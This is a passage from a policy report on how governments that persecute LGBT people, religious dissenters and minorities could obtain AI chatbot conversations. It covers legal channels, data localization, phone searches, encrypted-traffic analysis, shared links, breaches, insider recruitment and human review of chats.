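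The dark web case is even stronger, because the suspect had hidden his identity and children were at risk. Police can already read a suspect's email with a warrant, and it is hard to see why a murder suspect's questions to a chatbot should be treated differently.

EFF says the police should "get a warrant", and it asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, give users advance notice of legal demands, and publish regular counts of those demands, with bulk orders listed separately. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise notice and publish counts, and Anthropic also promises to "challenge or reject" requests that are too broad. Neither company counts bulk orders separately in its reports. Doing so would be the easiest of EFF's requests to meet and would show whether reverse-prompt warrants have become common.

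Warrant requirements may not protect at-risk users, because probable cause depends on what the law makes a crime. A judge in Virginia will not grant a warrant over the question of whether a woman is a lesbian, since the answer would not be evidence of any offense. In Salma's country, the same question could establish probable cause. The problem exists in the United States too, where some states have banned abortion or restricted medical care for transgender people. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court to resist a warrant for prompts about either. OpenAI's policy refers to human rights but doesn't name any crime for which the company would refuse to hand over a user's chats.

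## Which states can reach the data

A court in Salma's country can order OpenAI to hand over her chats, but the order has little force if the company has nothing to lose in that country. To get the chats, her government needs either leverage over the company or help from another government that has it.

### Four footholds

A state has the most power over companies incorporated under its own law. It can fine them, prosecute their directors or close them, wherever their servers are. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) explains that US authorities can compel data from any provider within their jurisdiction, including data stored abroad. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) cites Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 as proof that no US-headquartered company can promise to keep foreign data out of reach of US orders.

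If the servers are in the country, the police can enter the building and copy them. The disks are often encrypted, so the police may also need someone to unlock them, and a local employee is the easiest person to threaten. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores, reportedly after the authorities threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia.

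Investment gives a state weaker leverage over an AI company. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and state investors in November 2026, while regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a new funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A minority shareholder has no right to read users' chats, and there is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has asked to. But a company that needs the money may be slower to refuse a request from the investor's government.

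A state can also threaten to shut a provider out of its market. DeepSeek disappeared from South Korean app stores in February 2025 while the privacy regulator examined how it handled personal data, according to Fortune (2025). South Korea used its control over market access to protect users, but a hostile state could use the same control to demand their names. The threat doesn't work on providers that stay out of the market, as OpenAI and Anthropic have in Iran.

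### Asking the United States for help

Most hostile states have no strong foothold in an American AI company, so they have to ask the US government. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), one state obtains evidence in another through that state's authorities. A request for chats usually takes four steps:

1. The police send their request to their own justice ministry, which forwards it to the US Department of Justice.
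2. Lawyers at the department check it against the treaty and US law, and can refuse it.
3. A federal prosecutor asks an American judge for a search warrant.
4. The provider gives the data to the US authorities, who pass it on.

If the two countries have no treaty, a foreign court can send "letters rogatory", a request to an American court through diplomatic channels. This is usually slower than a request under a treaty.

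A request for Salma's chats should fail at the second or third step because dual criminality requires the act to be a crime in both states. A US judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign case only if the conduct would carry more than a year in prison under federal or state law. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down laws against private same-sex acts between adults, and the Constitution protects apostasy and blasphemy. However, the foreign police could describe the case as fraud or blackmail, and American officials would have to judge it mostly on the police's account.

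The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, created a faster route to data for governments that sign an "executive agreement" with the United States. In serious criminal cases, they can send orders directly to American providers without a US court approving each one. Only the United Kingdom (since 2022) and Australia (since 2024) have agreements in force. An agreement must safeguard human rights, the rule of law and privacy, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A state that jails people for being gay should therefore find it hard to get one. The Act also bars a partner from issuing orders on behalf of a third government, so Salma's police can't simply ask the British government to issue one for them.

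The United Kingdom made more than 20,000 requests in two years under one of these agreements, mostly to intercept communications rather than to obtain stored data, according to Balsillie Papers, which opposes an agreement for Canada. Daskal, who supports such agreements, criticizes the United Kingdom for using its own to back a demand that Apple be able to decrypt users' data. Under the Act, agreements may not create a duty to be able to decrypt data.

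### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could make it much easier for states to ask one another for data. By November 6, 2026, it had 95 signatories and three ratifications, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). The official UN record, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, lists the three states that have ratified it as Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it is not yet in force. By July 2026, six of the nine countries with a death penalty for apostasy had signed it: Brunei, Iran, Malaysia, the Maldives, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

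The United States has not signed the treaty and was still reviewing it in September 2026, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, an article by the American free speech group FIRE. Unless the United States joins, the treaty can't oblige its government to help anyone get data from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Despite its name, the treaty also covers electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Same-sex acts qualify in Uganda, where they carry a life sentence. FIRE warns that governments could raise their penalties to reach the threshold.

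The text, which the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces, gives states several grounds for refusing a request:

- **Dual criminality.** A state may refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law. It may also choose to help anyway.
- **National interest and domestic law.** It may refuse if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or public order, or if its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case.
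- **Persecution.** It has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their sex, race, language, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The persecution clause would cover a Uyghur user and the Nigerian humanist Mubarak Bala. It omits sexual orientation and gender identity, so a state that wanted to protect Salma would have to argue that "sex" includes them. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted that argument about another treaty in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), but an unwilling state could easily reject it.

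None of these grounds requires a state to refuse. Dual criminality also offers no protection when both states punish the same act. If a lesbian in Uganda used a chatbot from a Malaysian company, both countries' laws would make her a criminal. The treaty treats the condition as met even if the two countries classify the offense differently.

A state can get data preserved in another country more easily than it can get it disclosed. The country receiving the request must preserve the data for at least 60 days, even if the act under investigation is not a crime under its own law. It can refuse only if it has reserved the right to do so in such cases or another ground for refusal applies. The requesting state can ask that nobody tell the user. A country that would never hand over Salma's chats might still stop her from deleting them while it considered the request.

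The treaty would also give states more power over companies at home. Each party would have to let its authorities order anyone in its territory who controls data to hand it over, and order any provider that offers services there to hand over subscriber information, such as a name, phone number or payment details. Authorities would also have to be able to compel anyone who knows how a system works or is protected to explain it. Many governments already have these powers, but others would have to create them.

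The treaty requires safeguards that respect human rights and states that nothing in it permits the suppression of freedom of belief or expression, but each state applies those safeguards under its own law. Qatar rejected the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images as contrary to Sharia and its "social and cultural values", according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. Qatar made no reservation to the chapter on sharing evidence.

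The Budapest Convention, an older treaty, is already in force. It had 82 parties in June 2026, including the United States, Nigeria and Senegal, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Under the convention, the law of the state that receives a request determines most grounds for refusing it, so the American rule on dual criminality still protects the content of a user's chats.

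### What OpenAI's foreign-request clause allows

Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI may "in some cases" answer a foreign government's order for data directly, so that government may not need a treaty to get the data. The order must be one that a company in the requesting country would have to obey. Disclosure must also be consistent with US law, with international human rights laws, principles and norms, and with OpenAI's own terms and policies.

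A hostile state can easily meet the requirement about local law with an ordinary order from its own courts. The requirement to follow US law is more useful to Salma, but it protects only part of her record. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids an American provider from giving the content of communications directly to a foreign government that has no CLOUD Act agreement, but it doesn't forbid giving that government non-content data. Under the clause, the police could therefore obtain Salma's name, phone number and IP address without any American judge seeing the request.

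Whether OpenAI discloses her identity therefore depends on the human rights condition. A law against consensual same-sex acts violates international human rights law, as the committee held in *Toonen*, so OpenAI would have good grounds to refuse an order based on one. But OpenAI makes this decision itself, without outside review or a list of offenses for which it will always refuse. The policy also doesn't require foreign agencies to state the suspected crime, so an order for "account records" in a supposed fraud case might look harmless to the employee who checks it.

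OpenAI's usual advance notice might give Salma time to object or leave the country, but the policy doesn't specify whether a foreign gag order would stop the company from giving notice. OpenAI's transparency reports don't give figures by country, so outsiders can't check how it has used the clause. OpenAI could easily fix part of this by promising never to disclose any data, including a name, when the offense is being gay or leaving a religion.

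### China's intelligence law and DeepSeek

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help. The law requires the agencies to respect human rights, but not to get a court's approval before they ask a company for data. Some lawyers argue that "in accordance with law" means a company must help only where another law gives the agency the power it is using. That argument matters less if a company can't safely take it to an independent court.

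DeepSeek's own privacy policy shows that China has two of the four footholds. The policy, which DeepSeek (2026) updated in February, names a company in Hangzhou as responsible for users' data. It also states that DeepSeek collects, processes and stores the data in China, and may share it with law enforcement and "public authorities" when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the first version for European users, from December 2024, didn't mention where the data would be stored.

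DeepSeek also tells users in its policy not to enter sensitive data, including their ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexuality, but offers no special treatment for such data if they do. It keeps chats for as long as the user has an account unless she deletes them, and may keep data longer if she breaks its rules.

These documents show only what the Chinese authorities could demand. There is no publicly known case of them taking DeepSeek chats from users abroad. The policy covers only DeepSeek's own services. If another company runs a DeepSeek model on its servers, the user's data goes to that company, and the risk depends on where that company has a presence.

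### Data localization and the move to the Gulf

Some governments bring data within their reach through data localization laws, which require companies to store data about a country's users inside that country. Russia has had such a law since 2015 and blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply. Localization can protect people from foreign surveillance, but it doesn't protect Russians from surveillance by their own government.

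American AI companies also offer local storage voluntarily. OpenAI began with Europe in February 2025 and had added the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, Singapore and other countries by that October, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). In August 2026 it began to offer business and university customers in the UAE, which punishes same-sex acts, a guarantee that the model itself would run there too.

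Three facts about such an arrangement matter to users, and they can have different answers:

- **Where the data is stored.** For customers who choose the UAE, OpenAI keeps conversations, files, memory and backups there. It may keep billing details, logins and other account data elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.
- **Where it is processed.** The model's computations run on chips in the UAE, but OpenAI may do other work abroad, such as extracting the text of an uploaded PDF.
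- **Who holds the keys.** OpenAI encrypts stored data, as TechRadar's *OpenAI now lets business customers choose where their ChatGPT data is hosted* reports, but the residency terms don't state who can decrypt it or where those people work.

In a police raid, the most important factor is who holds the encryption keys. If only staff in California could unlock the disks, officers who seized them in Abu Dhabi would have unreadable data. The officers could still try to read the data while the chips were processing it, because ordinary processing requires unencrypted text, but that takes more skill than removing a disk. If an engineer in Abu Dhabi held the keys, the police could order the engineer to use them.

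Users often have no say in where their chats are stored. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* lists UAE University and NYU Abu Dhabi among the customers for local storage. A gay student who used his university's ChatGPT would have his chats stored wherever the university had chosen. A personal account doesn't come with local storage, so it might be safer for him.

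The UAE is also getting much larger facilities. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building Stargate UAE, a data center complex that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national-security adviser, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* estimates that the site could supply computing power within a 2,000-mile radius, which would include several other criminalizing states. Chips in Abu Dhabi could then process questions from users in those states, even if OpenAI stored the chats elsewhere.

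These plans may still change. OpenAI paused plans to lease a large data center in the UAE in September 2026, after wartime damage to similar sites, according to *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's summary of a Financial Times report.

Storing chats in a country that punishes some of the people who use the AI system exposes them to a risk they wouldn't face if the same company stored the chats elsewhere. Local servers don't automatically give the government access, however, and there are reasonable arguments for local hosting. Banks and hospitals may have a legal duty to keep data in the country, and OpenAI presents its program of national partnerships as an alternative to authoritarian AI.

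### One question on four chatbots

Suppose Salma asks four AI services the same question. Her country punishes same-sex acts, is neither China nor the United States, and has no CLOUD Act agreement with the latter.

| Chatbot | What her own government can compel | What another government can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Everything the provider keeps | Little, unless the provider has a foothold abroad |
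| Chinese, no local presence | Nothing without China's help, though it can block the app | China: everything the provider keeps |
| American, no local presence | Nothing without US help, though the provider may choose to give it her name | United States: account records with a subpoena, chats with a warrant |
| American, with local servers and staff | Data on the local servers, and whatever local staff can reach | United States: the same as above |

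A domestic chatbot is the most dangerous kind for an at-risk user. Her government needs only a local order to get her data, and no foreign official will ask whether her question should be a crime.

With the Chinese chatbot, the decision is up to Beijing. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. China doesn't criminalize same-sex acts, so its authorities may have no interest in Salma, but they could still hand over her chats as a favor to a friendly government. For a Uyghur exile, China is the hostile state, so he should rank these services differently.

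The American chatbot with no presence in her country gives her chats the best legal protection, because her government would have to persuade American officials and a judge. Her name is less protected, for the reasons above.

The local servers and staff largely remove that advantage. US law would still forbid the company from handing over her chats, but local law might require it, and the police could jail an employee until the company gave in. A provider can avoid this conflict by keeping the data, and everyone with access to it, outside the country.

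### When the United States is the hostile state

The comparison assumes that the US government is no threat to the user, which is wrong for some people. A woman in Texas who asks a chatbot about ending a pregnancy would be worse off with an American provider than with a foreign one that has no presence in the US. Dual criminality also could not be relied on to protect a woman abroad who asks the same question. The rule on search warrants counts crimes under state law, so a foreign government prosecuting an abortion could cite the laws of states that ban it. US intelligence agencies can also demand data about foreigners.

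Europeans have some more protection. Foreign agencies that want data from OpenAI's Irish company normally have to go through the Irish government, although the company has its own version of the foreign-request clause. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order normally justifies handing over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement such as an MLAT.

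Bala now lives in Germany, so if he used ChatGPT there, the authorities in Kano would have to overcome these rules to get his chats. They would be unlikely to succeed, because Ireland has abolished its own offense of blasphemy. A gay man living in Kano would have the weaker protection of OpenAI's American company.

European law is less effective against the United States. An American order to OpenAI's parent company may reach data that its Irish subsidiary holds, and the company would then have to break either American or European law. A CLOUD Act agreement could settle the conflict, but events in 2026 froze the negotiations between the EU and the United States, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). The GDPR also applies to DeepSeek when it serves Europeans, but DeepSeek collects their data directly into China and has no European establishment to fine. European regulators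 can therefore only keep the app out of their market, as South Korea did.

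## Seized devices, intercepted traffic, shared links and breaches

The simplest way for a hostile state to get a user's chats without asking the AI company is to take the user's phone, which requires neither a treaty nor a foothold in the company. Police in the United States already find chats this way in ordinary cases. A Washington Post review, reprinted in the Daily Herald, found a dozen court cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, police or an opposing party in a lawsuit had found the transcripts on the user's device.

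The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT* reports that police in Missouri arrested a 19-year-old student over damage to 17 vehicles. He reportedly gave them permission to search his phone, where they found a ChatGPT conversation in which he had allegedly written about smashing windshields and asked whether he would go to jail. The police didn't need OpenAI's help, so the company's warrant requirement and promise to notify users didn't protect him.

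Prosecutors may also use chats that have little to do with the crime. In a California arson case that Levenson describes, a federal affidavit mentioned that the defendant had told ChatGPT he once burned a Bible and "felt so liberated". He pleaded not guilty to the arson. The United States has no law against blasphemy, but in a country that does, a similar remark about the Quran could by itself lead to prosecution.

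### How police search phones in Egypt and nearby states

Human Rights Watch's *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (2023) draws on 120 interviews about Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia. It documents 45 arbitrary arrests of 40 LGBT people across the four countries other than Iraq. Security forces searched the person's phone every time, mostly by force or under threat of violence. They looked for photos, WhatsApp chats and dating apps such as Grindr.

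Some officers who found nothing fabricated evidence by installing a dating app on the detainee's phone, uploading photos and making up chats. A transgender woman in Jordan said officers used her phone to message each other and then took screenshots of the conversations.

In *Digital Crime Scenes*, Rigot (2022) examined 29 court files from Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia and interviewed 20 defense lawyers. Police had gathered most of the digital evidence by looking through people's devices. Rigot found no use of advanced forensic tools that recover deleted data, and the cases did not rely on requests to technology companies. Very little evidence could be enough for a charge, and one prosecutor relied on a text message that read "I like you".

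Many of these searches began for reasons unrelated to sexuality. Five of the eight Lebanese files started as investigations into something else, and three of the nine Tunisian files started when someone reported violence against them. Human Rights Watch found the same pattern among blackmail victims. Six went to the authorities, who arrested them all.

Police also use entrapment. An officer or informant sets up a fake profile, draws the target into a sexual conversation and arranges a meeting, where the police arrest him. In Egypt, they then search his phone and print screenshots of the conversation, which are sometimes the only evidence against him. Human Rights Watch documented 20 entrapment cases in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan, 16 of which led to arrest. The tactic predates dating apps. Rigot traces the first known cases in Egypt to 2001, when police arrested two men who had answered personal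 ads online.

The largest study, by the free expression organization ARTICLE 19 (2024), covers 5,205 people in eight countries of the Middle East and North Africa. According to its summary, 23 percent of survey respondents and interviewees had experienced police entrapment through apps. In the detailed findings, however, ARTICLE 19 reports that 159 survey respondents had experienced entrapment, 102 of them in Egypt. They made up 25 percent of the 641 people who reported abuse by the state, but only about 3 percent of all 5,018 respondents, who were free to skip questions. The researchers also chose interviewees because they had experienced arrest, abuse or violence. The study is therefore good evidence of how the police work, but not of how likely a gay man in Cairo is to be entrapped.

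Fingerprint and face unlocking made matters worse for people in custody. About seven of the 93 interviewees (8 percent) had such a feature turned on while in custody, and police used violence to make all of them unlock their phones with it. A passcode doesn't prevent a beating, but a detainee can claim to have forgotten it. One Egyptian quoted in ARTICLE 19's *Queer resistance to digital oppression* did this with his social media passwords. He had also disguised his dating app under another name and icon, and the police did not find it.

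Courts eventually threw out much of this evidence. Human Rights Watch reviewed the files of 23 prosecutions based on digital evidence, and most of the defendants won on appeal. Five were convicted and sentenced to between one and three years. But people who were acquitted or never charged could still be harmed in detention. The authorities also held 22 people without charge, one for 52 days in a police station.

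### What carries over to a chatbot app

None of these studies looked at chatbots, so what follows is inference. If Salma is logged in to ChatGPT when an officer opens her phone, he can read her saved chats and her memory settings. He can also search her history in the app for a word such as "lesbian".

It may be harder to explain away a prompt than a message. In November 2022, Egyptian police stopped a man near Tahrir Square and searched his phone, which he had cleaned in advance. They were about to return it when a man he knew from Grindr sent him sexual messages on WhatsApp. The police detained him, and he was beaten and survived an attempted rape. He insisted he didn't know the sender, whose number he had not saved, and the police eventually released him for lack of evidence. Salma couldn't blame an unknown sender for a question in her own account. She could say somebody had borrowed her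 phone, or that she was writing a novel, but an officer who is willing to invent evidence is unlikely to believe her.

Salma can delete a ChatGPT conversation more completely than a WhatsApp message, which may survive on the other person's phone. An officer who only scrolls through the app won't see any copy still awaiting deletion on OpenAI's servers. Removing the app without deleting the chats protects her much less, because her history returns if the officer makes her reinstall it and log in. A model that runs on the phone can also leave traces there.

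Entrapment doesn't carry over to chatbots in the same form, because there is normally no police officer at the other end of the conversation, but police can still fabricate evidence. An officer holding Salma's unlocked phone could type a question about lesbian bars, and the provider would store it as hers. The timestamp would show that she was already in custody, but that would help her only if her lawyer could get the record and the judge cared.

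A question to a chatbot could support a criminal charge in Egypt even if it doesn't prove a sexual act. Rigot's interviewees reported that Egyptian prosecutors were increasingly adding cybercrime charges, which need no such proof. The relevant law punishes infringing "any family principles or values in Egyptian society". A defense lawyer could argue that a private question infringes nobody's values, but only after the user had been arrested.

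After earlier research by ARTICLE 19, Grindr responded to these searches by introducing disguised icons, PINs and messages that delete themselves. Signal and WhatsApp later added similar features. Among ARTICLE 19's participants, 45 percent had disguised an app and 26 percent had used timed messages. Chatbot providers could offer both features, and a disguised icon would take very little work to add.

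### Has AI use led to an arrest in a hostile state?

No publicly confirmed case shows a state arresting or punishing someone for their sexuality, gender identity, belief or ethnicity because of an AI conversation, whether it got the conversation from a phone, a provider or anywhere else. The known arrests linked to AI use were for other reasons.

The closest example from a state that persecutes some of its people comes from China. In May 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man surnamed Hong, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to invent a story about a train crash that killed nine people. Mendoza (2023) reports in *China makes first known arrest over using ChatGPT to spread fake news* that the police found the story on a blogging platform and traced it to his company. According to Gizmodo's *Police in China Arrest Man for Allegedly Lying About a Train Crash*, they accused him of "picking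 quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad charge that China often uses against dissidents. But Hong's alleged offense was publishing a false story, and the police began with the public posts. Nothing suggests that they read his chats first or that he belonged to a persecuted group.

Two other cases began with the chats themselves. In Brazil, police arrested a man who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, after OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI supplied his identity and his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. He denied intending to harm the boy and was released without formal charges after 54 days in custody. In Strasbourg, French police arrested a man in April 2026 after an FBI tip that he had asked ChatGPT how to get a weapon and talked about killing an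 intelligence agent. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, he went to a psychiatric hospital and will face no charges because he had only talked to the chatbot.

Both men were suspected of planning violence, and the police had good reason to act quickly. The cases still show that foreign police can receive a conversation from an American company without requesting it, and that this can lead to an arrest. No question about sexuality or religion is known to have led to an arrest this way.

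The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Human Rights Watch published its report in February 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and ARTICLE 19 finished its surveys that July. People arrested this way also have strong reasons not to talk about it, and ARTICLE 19 withheld some detailed accounts for their safety. Since police in these countries already read WhatsApp, Grindr and Facebook Messenger, it would be surprising if they ignored a chatbot app on the same phone.

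### What encrypted traffic can reveal

A state can also learn something about a conversation without touching the phone, because encryption hides the words but not the amount or timing of the data. The amount and timing are more revealing with chatbots because they send each answer in small pieces as the model writes it. The sizes of the encrypted pieces roughly follow the lengths of the words, and the gaps between them depend on how quickly the model produces the text. Answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns.

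In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to guess the text of an answer from the lengths of its pieces, which they worked out from the sizes of intercepted packets. The model reconstructed 29 percent of answers and inferred the topic of 55 percent. Several providers then changed how they sent answers, for example by adding filler or grouping words together.

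In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or, who worked at Microsoft, showed that encrypted traffic could still reveal a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent them, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions, to 28 language models. They then trained software to tell the two groups apart by the size and timing of the encrypted traffic. For many of the models, the software scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines the share of flagged conversations that are on the target topic with the share of target conversations it finds.

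They also estimated how the software would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For many models, they could set it to flag only conversations on the topic and still find 5 to 20 percent of them. Suppose Salma's mobile operator watches a million conversations, 100 of which are about being gay. At that accuracy, the operator would flag 5 to 20 of those conversations and no others, and it already has the users' names.

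An operator would probably get worse results in practice. The researchers projected the result from a much smaller set of questions, and they tested one topic under controlled conditions. Real conversations may change subject, and the operator would have to train its software separately for each chatbot and retrain it as the models changed. Nobody has publicly shown that a government uses this technique, but a state with good engineers could try it, and the user would see no sign of it.

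OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, which obscures the piece's size. Mistral and xAI also introduced fixes. Microsoft said its change weakened the attack enough that the company no longer considered it a practical risk. However, the study tested random filler, sending words in batches and inserting dummy data, and found that each weakened the attack but none stopped it completely. A VPN makes the pattern harder for the operator to use, but not for the VPN company.

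### Shared links that search engines found

Users sometimes publish their own conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot let users create a web link that opens a chat for anyone who has it. Search engines indexed many of these pages, and public web archives saved copies. OpenAI had offered a checkbox that made a shared chat discoverable by search engines, but withdrew it in the summer of 2025 after a public outcry.

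*Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 study by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, collected such chats in August 2025 and used a language model to analyze 100,342 of them. The study found private information in 8,131 chats, or about 8 percent. Most of this information was places, names and other personal details. Health information made up less than 4 percent of the disclosures.

In the study's longer conversations (those with roughly 15,000 characters or more of the user's own writing), 60 percent of private disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. This result is based on 407 conversations containing 1,182 disclosures. Disclosures rated "high risk" were less concentrated at the end, with 54 percent in the last quarter, compared with 65 percent of low-risk ones.

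People may lower their guard as a conversation goes on or, as the researchers acknowledge, they may give general background first and details only when the chatbot needs them. Either way, a user can easily forget what a long chat contains by the time she shares it. Salma might spend an hour discussing how to tell friendship from love and mention Nour and the pharmacy only at the end. If she then sends the link to a cousin because the early advice was good, the cousin can also read about Nour and the pharmacy.

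The study can't show how many chats exposed an at-risk user. It has no separate categories for sexual orientation, religion or ethnicity, because people rarely state them directly and reviewers would find it hard to agree on how to interpret hints. When three experts checked a sample of 200 chats, the software had found only 69 percent of those with private information. Everyone in the study had chosen to create a link, so people with a dangerous secret are probably underrepresented.

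The original links no longer work because the companies removed them or changed how sharing works, but this doesn't delete copies already made. A small group of academics gathered over 100,000 chats within a month and promised to delete their copies. A security service could have gathered as many in the same time.

### Breaches and exposed databases

A user who never shares a link still depends on the provider to secure its servers. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak thought others had probably found the database too, because it was so easy to find.

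Salma's government would normally need China's help to get her DeepSeek chats, but while the database was open, any competent official could have copied its contents remotely. There is no public evidence that a government did.

ChatGPT had a smaller leak on March 20, 2023, when a bug in open-source software let some users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI took the service offline to fix the bug and later found that it might also have exposed the names, email addresses, billing addresses and partial card details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. ChatGPT titles each chat with a summary, so a title alone could reveal what Salma had asked. But the bug showed titles to random strangers, so an investigator could not have used it to look her up.

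### Employees whom a state recruits

A government can also pay someone who already has access, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. US prosecutors, who brought the case in 2019, said that people working for the Saudi government recruited both men in 2014 and 2015 to look up information about its critics. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

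Alzabarah allegedly did far more damage. Prosecutors say he looked into more than 6,000 accounts in about six months of 2015, including some that the Saudi police had already asked Twitter about through its official emergency channel. When his managers confronted him that December, he flew to Saudi Arabia, and he has never stood trial. He had access to data including email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The posts were already public, so the Saudi government needed this non-content data to find out who had written them.

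At least one family believes the stolen data led to a prison sentence. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker in Riyadh, had mocked the government from an anonymous Twitter account. Saudi authorities arrested him in 2018, and a court sentenced him to 20 years. His sister blames the spies at Twitter for exposing him, although nobody has proved the connection in court.

No public case shows a state recruiting an AI company's employee to obtain users' chats. The method would transfer easily to AI companies, though, because their staff may be able to see both account details and conversations. A recruit could also ignore rules on warrants, human rights and user notice, and a transparency report would not count the accounts he searched. How many accounts a recruit could search depends on how much access the company gives its staff for their ordinary work.

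## Employees and contractors who read conversations

AI companies let some employees and contractors read chats as part of their ordinary work. They may read a chat to check or improve the chatbot's answers, or because safety software has flagged it. Christakis found that all five providers he compared reserve the right to have people read conversations, and that users typically can't tell who may see theirs or under what safeguards.

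### Chats chosen to improve the chatbot

A company can train a model on a chat without anyone reading it, but it needs people to make judgments, such as which of two answers is better. The company, or an outsourcing firm it hires, picks a sample of chats and shows them to reviewers, usually without the user's name or email address.

Google detaches Gemini chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, but what the user wrote can still identify her, as with the de-identified logs in the New York Times case. Deleting the original chat doesn't remove the reviewed copy.

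Anthropic tells consumers that its employees can't read their chats by default. One exception is when users agree to share a chat while giving feedback. A user who clicks the thumbs-up button might think she is rating only one reply, but Anthropic may store the whole conversation, and it keeps feedback for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

### Chats flagged for safety

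According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers, blocklists and other tools scan what users write and do, and flag conversations or accounts. "Trained personnel" then assess what was flagged in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.

A safety reviewer may see much more of a user's life than someone who rates single answers. The record also has to stay linked to the user's account so that the company can ban her or tell the police who she is.

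At Anthropic, only designated members of the Trust & Safety team may read flagged chats, and only when they need to. According to *Claude privacy*, a post by the privacy software company Anonyome, Anthropic keeps these chats for up to two years. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a clause under which Anthropic uses flagged chats for safety research and to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training.

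| Provider | When a person may read a consumer's chat | Who reads it | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After a safety flag, or to improve models unless the user opts out | "Trained personnel" for flagged chats | No maximum for flagged chats |
| Anthropic | After a safety flag, or when the user sends feedback | Designated Trust & Safety staff for flagged chats | Five years for feedback, reportedly up to two for flagged chats |
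| Google (Gemini) | For quality checks and safety | Reviewers, including contractors | Up to three years |
| Meta | For quality checks and safety | Employees and contractors | Unclear |

Meta's row leaves out a WhatsApp mode from May 2026 whose chats the company can't read. A later section covers that mode. Anthropic publishes the locations of the outside companies that receive its data, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in these documents where the people who read flagged chats live.

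### What contractors have seen

In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors who rated conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies. The contractors worked through two outsourcing companies, Outlier and Alignerr. Meta said it limits the personal information contractors see and has rules for handling it. The report relies on a few workers' accounts, so we can't tell from it how often this happened, but removing account names clearly doesn't keep users anonymous when they type their own names.

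The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported in early 2026 on workers in Nairobi who labeled video from Meta's AI glasses. The workers described footage of people undressing and having sex. Kenya punishes sex between men with up to 14 years in prison, so a reviewer there could see footage of acts that are crimes under local law.

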